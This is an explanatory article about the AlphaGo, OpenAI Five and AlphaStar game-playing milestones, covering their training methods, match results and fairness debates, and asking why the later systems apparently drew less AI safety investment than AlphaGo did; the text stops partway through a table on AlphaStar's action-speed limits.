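# OpenAI Five and AlphaStar after AlphaGo: why later game-playing milestones moved AI safety investment less

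## What were the three game-playing results, and what counts as AI safety investment?

AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that beat leading human players at three different games between 2016 and 2019. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, built AlphaGo for the board game Go and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI, in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. Each win was a milestone, meaning a publicly reported result in which an AI system first reaches a named level of performance.

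One account holds that AlphaGo's win drew money and people into AI safety, the effort to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, while the wins at Dota 2 and StarCraft II drew little money and few people. Yet both games are in several ways harder for a machine than Go. Testing the account requires some knowledge of the games, firm dates, and a measurable definition of "investment".

### The three games

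In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones with no empty point left beside them come off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, earns gold by killing weak computer-run units, and spends the gold on items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Players choose from 117 heroes, of which OpenAI Five could handle 17.

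Professionals usually play Blizzard's StarCraft II one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), sends workers to gather resources, constructs buildings and raises an army. Players must run this economy while controlling individual units in battle. No single strategy beats all the others, so good players scout to see what their opponent is building.

The table compares the games on the features that matter most for machine play. The figures for Go and Dota 2 come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). Most of the StarCraft II figures come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). The one-hour upper limit comes from *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of that system.

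| | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | Everything not near one's own team | Opposing units that one's own units cannot see |
| Length of a game | About 150 moves | About 20,000 decision steps in 45 minutes | Thousands of actions in about ten minutes, up to an hour at most |
| Possible actions at each step | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | About 10^26 |
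| Timing | Players alternate | Real time | Real time |

The action counts are not directly comparable, so they don't show that StarCraft II is 10^23 times as hard as Go. The rules of Go fix the number of legal moves, while in a video game the developers decide how finely to divide a continuous map and how much one action includes. When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five that June, it divided each hero's options into 170,000 actions, of which about 1,000 were valid at a typical moment. Its later paper gives a different range. The StarCraft II figure is so large because a single AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Fifty units alone allow 2^50 possible selections, or about 10^15.

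The differences in hidden information and length hold up better. Practice also takes more computation in Dota 2, whose game logic needs milliseconds to advance by one tick, while a Go program needs nanoseconds. AlphaGo searched ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Doing the same in Dota 2 would take vastly more computation, and the program would have to guess part of the opponent's position. Real-time play gives computers an advantage, though, because they can react quickly and click precisely, which doesn't help in Go.

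### Reinforcement learning, self-play and policies

All three systems used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the system observes into its next action. In self-play, the system practises against current or earlier copies of itself.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates all three ideas. A win earns a reward of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A policy for this game is three probabilities. A system might start by playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, against a copy of itself with the same probabilities. Paper then earns on average 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round, while rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25, so training makes paper more likely. Once both copies mostly play paper, scissors becomes the best reply,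 and after that rock again. The only policy an opponent can't exploit is to play each option a third of the time.

That circle is a hazard of self-play, because a system can keep beating its latest copy while losing the ability to beat an older one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post that accompanied the system's final result in October, uses the same game to explain the problem. DeepMind's remedy was league training, a form of self-play in which many agents (individual players) train together and some of them serve only to find the others' weaknesses.

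In the real games, the policy is a neural network. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Theirs had about 159 million parameters, while a policy for rock-paper-scissors needs only three probabilities. The history matters because a player who sees only part of the map has to remember what they saw earlier. Long games also make learning harder. In rock-paper-scissors, the reward arrives after one action, so it is clear which action earned it. A StarCraft II agent takes thousands of actions before it wins or loses, and the final score doesn't show which ones mattered.

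### A timeline, October 2015 to October 2019

This section gives both the date a match was played and the date it was announced where the two differ, because nobody outside a company can respond to a match the company has kept private.

- October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0. DeepMind made the result public on 27 January 2016.
- 9–15 March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind puts the audience at more than 200 million people.
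- 11 August 2017: An OpenAI bot won a one-on-one version of Dota 2 against the professional player Dendi, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. In OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) the company named a full team of five as its next step.
- 25 June 2018: OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, which had begun to beat amateur and semi-professional teams under restricted rules.
- 5 August 2018: OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third game, for which, as OpenAI (2018) reported the next day, the audience had deliberately picked it a bad set of heroes.
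- 22–23 August 2018: OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International in Vancouver, to the professional team paiN Gaming and then to a group of Chinese stars. It kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each, by the account in OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).
- 19 December 2018: AlphaStar beat the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in private, having already beaten Komincz's teammate Dario "TLO" Wünsch by the same score.
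- 24 January 2019: DeepMind announced both wins. In an exhibition game Komincz beat a prototype that, like a human player, could see detail only in the part of the map on its screen.
- 13 April 2019: OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI retired it from competition two days later.
- 30 October 2019: DeepMind reported in the journal *Nature* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official server, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

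AlphaGo beat Lee in public over one week, and the result left little to dispute. The later results came in stages. When OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI (2019) noted that both its system and AlphaStar had previously beaten good professionals in private but lost their live professional matches. Anyone looking for a response to "the StarCraft result" must first choose January or October 2019 as the starting date. For Dota 2, the possible dates range from August 2017 to April 2019.

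### What counts as AI safety investment

AI safety investment here means money, staff and new organisations devoted to reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Each needs a separate count because one can grow without the others.

Deciding what counts as AI safety investment is harder. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt at a count, included the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people destroys humanity or its prospects. It excluded near-term AI policy and work done for other reasons on verifying, auditing or controlling software. This definition keeps ordinary computer science from dominating the count of a very small field, but it misses a researcher who saw AlphaGo play, grew worried, and began to study the reliability of neural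 networks without mentioning superintelligence.

Spending lags behind grant decisions because universities take months to pass money on and the work comes after the award. AI Impacts tried to count money when the work took place. For research grants that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded in 2015, it assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest afterwards. This lag complicates the AlphaGo question, because part of the spending in 2016, the year of the Lee match, came from decisions donors had made before anyone outside DeepMind knew AlphaGo could beat a professional.

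Staff numbers lag for a different reason: employers have to find people. Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers in 2016 arrived right at the end of the year, so they would barely raise an annual average. Spending can also rise while the number of people in the field stays the same. Several researchers moved in this period from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were much higher. By AI Impacts' method, a lightly funded researcher who made that move could cost roughly ten times as much as before.

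A new organisation can be a slow sign of a response, because it usually needs a host, a first grant and a director before it can be announced, and its founding date is a poor guide to when it began to do much. In February 2017 AI Impacts listed new academic centres whose grants were only then coming through, and warned that slow hiring would hold back their spending. Counting organisations also gives a two-person group the same weight as a large research centre.

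These delays mean that a match could affect spending years later. A donor persuaded by the Lee match in March 2016 might make a grant that autumn for work done in 2017 and 2018. The same interval after the OG match runs into 2020 and 2021. A longer interval leaves more time for other causes to raise spending, so a rise after a match is weak evidence that the match caused it unless someone can connect the funding decision to the match.

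### The claim in two parts

The claim to be tested is that AlphaGo raised AI safety investment above the level it would otherwise have reached, and that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar raised it much less.

There is some reason to take the claim about AlphaGo seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published researchers' reactions in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) within a day or so of the Fan Hui announcement. Francesca Rossi of IBM had not expected the result so soon, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. But these researchers already worked on AI or its risks, and their surprise does not show that AlphaGo led anyone to fund safety work or take a job in it.

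OpenAI and DeepMind both mentioned safety when presenting the later systems, so any weaker response from donors and researchers was not due to silence on the subject. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman opened the August 2018 match with a speech, published as *OpenAI Five intro*, that described the company's mission as both pushing the limits of AI and ensuring that future systems are "safe and aligned with human values". In January 2019, DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's league training might help make AI systems more robust.

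The comparison with the later systems assumes that AlphaGo increased safety investment. If investment would have grown just as fast in 2016 and 2017 without the Lee match, then OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not have less effect than AlphaGo. Whether they moved investment "much less" also depends on whether growth is measured in dollars or percentages. An increase from $2 million to $4 million a year is 100%, while an increase from $40 million to $50 million is 25% but five times as large in dollars. AI safety was small enough in 2016, at perhaps $6.6 million by AI Impacts' estimate, for a few large grants to produce a large percentage increase, so growth rates alone will tend to favour AlphaGo over anything that came later.

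## How did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learn, and how well did they play?

Whether OpenAI Five and AlphaStar gave people as much reason for concern as AlphaGo depends partly on how the two systems learned and how well they played. OpenAI Five began with random play and learned by playing against itself, guided by a detailed list of rewards that its developers wrote. AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million human games, then practised in a league designed to find its weaknesses.

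### What OpenAI Five received and what it controlled

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as numbers rather than screen images. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and on every fourth frame a program passed the network about 16,000 numbers. Most of them described up to 189 heroes, buildings and lesser creatures, including each one's position, speed, attack damage and health over the last 16 steps. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the network kept receiving the last visible values. Berner and colleagues used numbers because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing needed for training.

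The core of OpenAI Five's network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next as memory. The LSTM held 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network with identical parameters each controlled one of the team's five heroes. Teammates share vision in Dota 2, so the copies received nearly the same inputs, plus one that identified the hero each controlled.

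At each step the network first chose a type of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. In the games against OG, about eight types were available on average. The network then chose a target, either one of the 189 units or a point on a small grid around a unit.

Hand-written rules determined which items a hero bought, in what order it improved its abilities, and how the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, moved. The developers gave the network control of only a few actions at first and added more over time, but stopped once the system was strong enough without the rest.

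OpenAI also used a separate calculation to choose heroes before the game. A pool of 17 heroes allows 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams. The network could estimate its chance of winning from the first few frames of a game, so OpenAI computed that estimate for every pairing in advance. On each turn, a search program then picked the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best chance of winning if the opponents replied as well as they could.

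### Rewards for more than winning

A Dota 2 game produces one result after about 20,000 steps, so OpenAI rewarded events that experienced players consider good and penalized those they consider bad. This approach is called reward shaping. The table lists some of the rewards and penalties.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
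| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | +0.2 | The hero who gained them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Losing the team's courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |

At the start of a game, the reward for destroying a barracks was larger than the reward for winning, but OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. After 40 minutes the factor was 0.6^4, or about 0.13, and a barracks was worth less than 0.8. Without this reduction, the last minutes would have produced most of the reward, because heroes grow much stronger during a game, and training would have neglected the opening. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so one side could gain only at the other's expense.

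Another adjustment, called team spirit, set how far the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3 the earner receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started at 0.3 and ended at 1. Selfish rewards make it easier for a beginner to learn which of its own actions helped, while shared rewards match the aim of the game.

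In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent without the shaped rewards, so its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The agent consistently beat a hand-written program, but it needed far more games to reach a given level than an agent trained with the shaped rewards.

The list also only approximated what OpenAI wanted. While investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Training had not found this improvement, probably because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same.

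### Proximal policy optimization

The training algorithm turns these rewards into small changes to the network's parameters. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed at the company and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Of the methods the Dota team considered early on, PPO was the first to show any progress.

PPO needs to know whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, V, a second output of the network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The surprise at each step is

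δ = reward + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose V is 2.0 before a fight and 2.5 after it, and the fight itself earned 0.3. Ignoring the tiny discount, the surprise is 0.3 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.8. The action's advantage, A, adds up this surprise and the later ones, each weighted about 5% less than the one before. After three seconds a surprise has lost most of its weight, so the value function has to carry most of the information about what an action is worth in the long run.

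The simplest use of the advantage is to make actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely. But the recorded games come from the policy as it was before the update. If training changes the policy a lot on the strength of those games, they no longer show how the new policy would fare, and performance can collapse. PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let r be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average, over all recorded actions, of

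min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any r below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

If an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of +1, raising the probability to 12% makes r = 1.2 and the expression 1.2. Raising it further to 15% makes r = 1.5, but the minimum selects the clipped term, which stays at 1.2, so the extra change brings no gain. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability below 8% brings no gain. If the policy has moved the wrong way and made this bad action more likely, at 15%, the minimum selects the unclipped term, −1.5, rather than −1.2, and the full penalty pushes the probability back down.

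Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring random actions as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because it failed badly on one task.

Out-of-date games were also a problem in Dota 2. Some of OpenAI's machines played while others updated the network. At first the playing machines sent their data only after a game ended, when it could be several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. Later they sent about 34 seconds of play at a time.

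### How far ahead the rewards counted

The discount γ determines how much a reward minutes away affects a decision now. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon, H, in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds. Berner and colleagues give the horizon as 180 seconds, which corresponds to γ = 0.99926 before rounding. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

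OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. When a decision makes it possible to capture a tower ten minutes later, a 180-second horizon gives the reward for the tower less than 4% of its full weight at the time of the decision, compared with about 49% for an 840-second horizon.

A longer horizon helps only if training can still link actions to the rewards they led to. To test this, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons, up to 12 minutes, produced agents that won more often against the starting version, although the gains shrank towards the end. This suggests that PPO could link actions to consequences thousands of steps later. It doesn't show that the agent formed explicit plans, because a good value function could produce the same behaviour by assigning high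 values to promising situations.

### Choosing opponents and encouraging variety

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Playing older versions protected it against cycling through the same strategies, which self-play can cause.

Each older version had a score, and a higher score made it a more likely opponent. An old version's score fell when the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the old version won. The current agent therefore kept playing versions that could still beat it and played much weaker ones less and less.

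Agents trained by self-play can also settle into a habit that works well enough against copies of themselves. At one stage all five heroes moved around as a group and fought whatever they met, giving up the gold and experience available elsewhere on the map. In response, OpenAI assigned heroes to random parts of the map in training and penalised them for leaving. A later test found that this made little difference.

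OpenAI also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, in each game. Early agents always lost to Roshan, so they learned to avoid it, and would have kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough to win. Because Roshan sometimes had almost no health, the agents occasionally killed it and discovered the reward. The agents also practised with random heroes and with varied starting strength and items.

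The developers based the item variations partly on records of what human players buy. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only use of data from human games. The developers also built their own knowledge of Dota 2 into the rewards, the scripted decisions and the training exercises, so OpenAI Five did not learn the game from its rules alone.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. During those ten months, the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI added heroes, inputs and actions. A neural network normally can't accept an extra input without a change to its structure, and the usual solution is to train a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead developed techniques it called surgery, which altered the trained network while preserving what it had learned.

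The simplest case is adding a new input. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2a + 3b from two inputs, and the developers want to add a third, c. If they give c a weight of zero, the unit computes 2a + 3b + 0c, which is the same number. The network plays exactly as before, and further training can move the weight away from zero if c proves useful. OpenAI used this method to add inputs such as the time until certain creatures next appear.

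Enlarging the LSTM was harder because its output feeds back in as input. If the new weights had been zero, all the new units would have stayed identical, and large random weights would have disrupted the old units. OpenAI used random weights small enough not to reduce the agent's measured skill. In August 2018, a few days after the losses at The International, it used this method to double the LSTM to 4,096 units, which raised the parameter count from about 44 million to 157 million.

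OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. When the network first took over from a script in deciding when to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, it made worse decisions than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to these bad decisions. The team then introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raised the share to 100%, going back if skill fell.

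OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries. The last, about a week before the match against OG, moved the system to a new version of the game. The method couldn't easily remove parts of the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in place. It also seems to have limited the system's final strength, since an agent OpenAI later trained from scratch under the final settings became stronger.

### OpenAI Five against professional teams

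OpenAI Five lost in public in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner and colleagues also list private matches from the months between, which suggest that the improvement was less sudden than the public matches make it appear.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Private |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Public |
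| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Private |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Private |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Private |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Public |

PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that the 2018 version of OpenAI Five let invisible opponents escape and put wards, items that reveal part of the map, in useless places. After its defeats at The International that year, The Wire reported that its five heroes tended to stay together even when this exposed them to attack. The Wire also blamed a recent rule change that left each team with a single courier. OpenAI disagreed about the courier and blamed too little training, software bugs and the remaining scripted decisions.

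By April 2019 OpenAI Five was much stronger, and OpenAI measured a 99.9% win rate for it against the version that had played at The International. That figure overstates the improvement, because the games used the then-current version of Dota 2 and the older agent had trained on an earlier one.

OG knew about some of the old weaknesses and tried to exploit them. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the team chose unusual heroes and tactics for the first game and kept it competitive early on, but lost the larger fights that followed. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning that game at 52.8% before OG chose its first hero and 65.1% afterward. The estimate fell about five minutes into the game, when OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and reached 95% after OpenAI Five did the same at around 18 minutes. The first game took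 38 minutes and the second took 21.

Luck is a poor explanation for the two wins against OG. OpenAI Five would have won both games a quarter of the time against an equally strong team, but it had also won its previous ten games against professional teams, and the chance of winning twelve in a row against equal opponents is 1 in 4,096. OG may have been a weaker opponent than its title suggests, though. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) pointed out a day after the match that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world. Irpan still thought the result was no fluke and that with enough training the system could beat the highest-ranked teams too. All these games used a version of Dota 2 with a reduced choice of heroes and items.

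### The public Arena

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five, because a team that plays only two games has little time to look for weaknesses. The event, called OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April 2019 and tested whether anyone could beat the system reliably. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams.

That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned and OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, the system won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The abandoned games can explain an inconsistency in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, which gives the number of wins without them but the percentage with them. Neither percentage is obviously right. Many people quit because they were losing, so leaving out their games understates the system's success. Others left right after choosing heroes, before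 play had begun, or because of technical problems, and those games are little evidence of its skill. Leaving out all the abandoned games raises the loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%.

The 42 losses are more informative than the average. The first came after six hours and 459 games, by GamesBeat's count. ONE Esports identified the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which took 45 minutes to win. Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won ten, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reported.

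ONE Esports described how that team did it. Its players avoided the large fights at which OpenAI Five excelled and attacked in different parts of the map at once. They kept the buildings in their own base well protected by killing the system's weaker units before they could reach it. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to return to defend its main building, the ancient.

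The ten wins came in a row. If humans had an independent 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of that streak would have been 1 in 10^20. The team had found a strategy that worked repeatedly. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so the system couldn't adapt. A system can therefore win 99% of its games against the public and still be almost certain to lose to a skilled team that knows what to do.

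Greg Brockman of OpenAI took a more favourable view, stressing in a statement quoted by GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy trick like those that defeat ordinary game programs. The evidence fits that narrower claim, since the winning strategy took coordination and most of the players who beat the system held the game's highest rank. Brockman acknowledged that the scripted decisions were a weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but expected the system to be able to learn about invisibility.

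Berner and colleagues found another weakness in the training games. The hero Earthshaker can raise a long ridge that blocks movement. OpenAI Five handled the geometry of this ability badly, so it rated the hero much lower than people do.

### AlphaStar's start in human games

AlphaStar learned differently because StarCraft II is especially hard to learn from random play. To use flying units, a player must gather the right resources, construct several buildings in order and then control the units well. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse at first if it tries any of this, so trial and error keeps leading it back to ground combat.

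Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, had been on the team that won the first competition for StarCraft programs in 2010, when most entries followed hand-written rules. He wondered then whether a program could learn the game, but told Scientific American that it had been too early. By the time of AlphaStar, Blizzard had released a large collection of anonymous human games.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar's first policy on 971,000 games played by people in the top 22%. At each moment, the network received the game situation and predicted the player's next action. Training reduced the gap between its predicted probabilities and the action the player took. A second round of training used only 16,000 games, all won by very highly rated players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agent was better than 84% of ranked players.

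The policy also received a summary of the strategy in the game it was imitating, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. During the later reinforcement learning, DeepMind often gave the agent such a summary from a human game and a small reward for following it. A penalty also discouraged the agent from drifting too far from the imitation policy. Both measures kept the agent practicing strategies that it might otherwise have dropped before learning to play them well.

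Vinyals and colleagues measured how much this mattered in a simplified setting with one map, one race and a shorter training run. They used Elo ratings, on which a larger gap means a more one-sided match, and set a program that does nothing at 0. An agent trained without human data reached 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation reached 1,020, and adding the penalty and the strategy summaries raised that to 1,540. At this scale AlphaStar depended on human examples of good play, though a much longer run without them might have done better.

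AlphaStar's main reward was simpler than OpenAI Five's: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind applied no discount, so the result counted as much for early actions as for late ones. As in PPO, the algorithm calculated the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent played the game, and limited the ratio's effect. During training, the value function received information about the opponent's hidden units, but the policy did not, so AlphaStar couldn't use it to choose actions. The extra information made predictions of who was winning more accurate and the learning signal less noisy. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, and agents trained without it won 22%.

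### League training

StarCraft II resembles rock-paper-scissors in that each combination of units is strong against some combinations and weak against others. With plain self-play, AlphaStar could therefore have cycled through strategies, with each new version beating the one before it but the system never becoming harder to beat.

A standard remedy, fictitious self-play, has the agent practise against all its past versions equally. This works in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that faces a balanced mixture of all three moves gains nothing by specialising against any one of them, but it wastes effort in a large game. For example, if the past versions were eight rock players, one paper player and one scissors player, an agent that plays paper would spend 80% of its games beating rock and only 10% against scissors, the only opponent that beats it.

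DeepMind's version chooses opponents according to how difficult they are. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, the opponent receives the weight

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Taking p = 2 for illustration, each rock player has a weight of 0, the paper player 0.25 and the scissors player 1. The agent now spends 80% of its games against scissors, 20% against paper and none against rock.

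An agent that trains only against its past versions may not face the strategy that would expose a weakness. League training therefore adds exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an exploiter that always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds against it and loses 30%. The exploiter is a poor player, since anyone can beat it with scissors, but the main agent loses to it more often than it wins while it overplays rock. Training against the exploiter therefore pushes the main agent towards a balanced policy.

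The league had twelve agents in training at any time:

- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players chosen by difficulty, and 15% against opponents they had forgotten how to beat and past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents. Once one of them beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy.
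- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league, including its past members.

After 44 days, the league had almost 900 saved players. In one match that Rock Paper Shotgun watched, AlphaStar built a defensive wall with a planned gap and used a single unit to close it. Vinyals said it had learned to do this through reinforcement learning in general, but especially from the exploiters, which attacked the main agents whenever their wall was imperfect.

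Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately, again in the simplified setting. Self-play alone produced a strong agent, rated 1,519, but it forgot some of what it had learned. It won on average only 46% of games against the past version that gave it the most trouble. Mixing self-play with practice against difficult past players raised that figure to 71% but the rating only to 1,540. Adding both types of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824. The circling problem therefore did occur in StarCraft II, and a high rating alone did not reveal it.

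### AlphaStar's results

The first public results came from an earlier version of the league, which trained for 14 days and could play only Protoss, against Protoss, on one map. AlphaStar beat Wünsch and Komincz 5–0 each and lost an exhibition game to Komincz. The 10–1 total combines results from different agents, because the exhibition prototype was a separate agent with only seven days of training. Wünsch normally plays Zerg, so he was not using his best race.

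In the two 5–0 series, DeepMind used a different agent for each game, drawn from the league's least exploitable mixture of players. A human professional who loses the first game of a series usually learns something to use in the second, but here a weakness in one agent might not exist in the next.

DeepMind tested the later version of AlphaStar more broadly by entering it under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official server. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they would face it. The server matched it with opponents the same way it matches human players. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

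| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games can't be compared directly with OpenAI Five's 99% win rate, because Battle.net matches players with opponents of similar strength, while anyone could enter the Arena. AlphaStar's three ratings were all high enough for Grandmaster.

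AlphaStar's ratings were below world-champion level. Vinyals and colleagues used Blizzard's rating model, which converts a gap in points into a probability of winning, to estimate Wünsch's rating at 6,334. At that rating, Wünsch would have won about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. AlphaStar later played a handful of informal show matches against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, but these are weaker evidence of its level than its 90 rated games. OpenAI Five beat the reigning champions at a reduced version of its game, while AlphaStar ranked in the top fraction of a percent of players at the full version of its own.

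Strong players could still see faults in AlphaStar's play. Komincz said in DeepMind's announcement that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Observers criticised its scouting, its placement of buildings and its play in long games. Poor scouting is a serious fault in a game of hidden information. AlphaStar may have struggled in long games because it had little practice at them, since an average game lasted only about ten minutes.

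Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the Battle.net games did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for ways to beat it. An opponent who noticed a weakness usually had no second game to exploit it, and often couldn't tell that the account belonged to AlphaStar. OpenAI Five's Arena record would have looked much better under those conditions, because the team that beat it ten times in a row would have played it only once.

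## Were the matches fair to the human players?

A program can win a real-time game by making better decisions than its opponent, or by acting faster and more precisely than any person could. Computers have long been faster than people, so a win through speed alone is little evidence of progress in AI. AlphaStar had large advantages in speed and vision in the StarCraft II matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. DeepMind had removed most of these advantages by October. OpenAI Five had a smaller advantage in speed, but its opponents had to play a reduced version of Dota 2.

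AlphaGo's matches raised few questions about fairness. Go players take turns, and a person entered the board position into AlphaGo and placed its stones. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game-playing programs, argues that a camera and a robotic arm would hardly have made AlphaGo a better player or the match fairer.

### AlphaStar's speed in January 2019

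StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In its announcement, DeepMind reported an average of 277 APM for AlphaStar, 390 for Grzegorz Komincz and 678 for Dario Wünsch. AlphaStar also took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

Many viewers disagreed, because an average over a whole match hides short bursts. Much of a StarCraft game is quiet, and a few seconds of fighting can decide it. According to Irpan, broadcast viewers saw AlphaStar reach 900 and even 1,500 APM, far above any human rate. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* singled out the average APM claim for scepticism. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded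 both players' and that rapid-fire keys had inflated Wünsch's figure.

DeepMind had in fact limited AlphaStar's bursts. The table converts the limits that Irpan lists into numbers of actions.

| Period | Highest average APM | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
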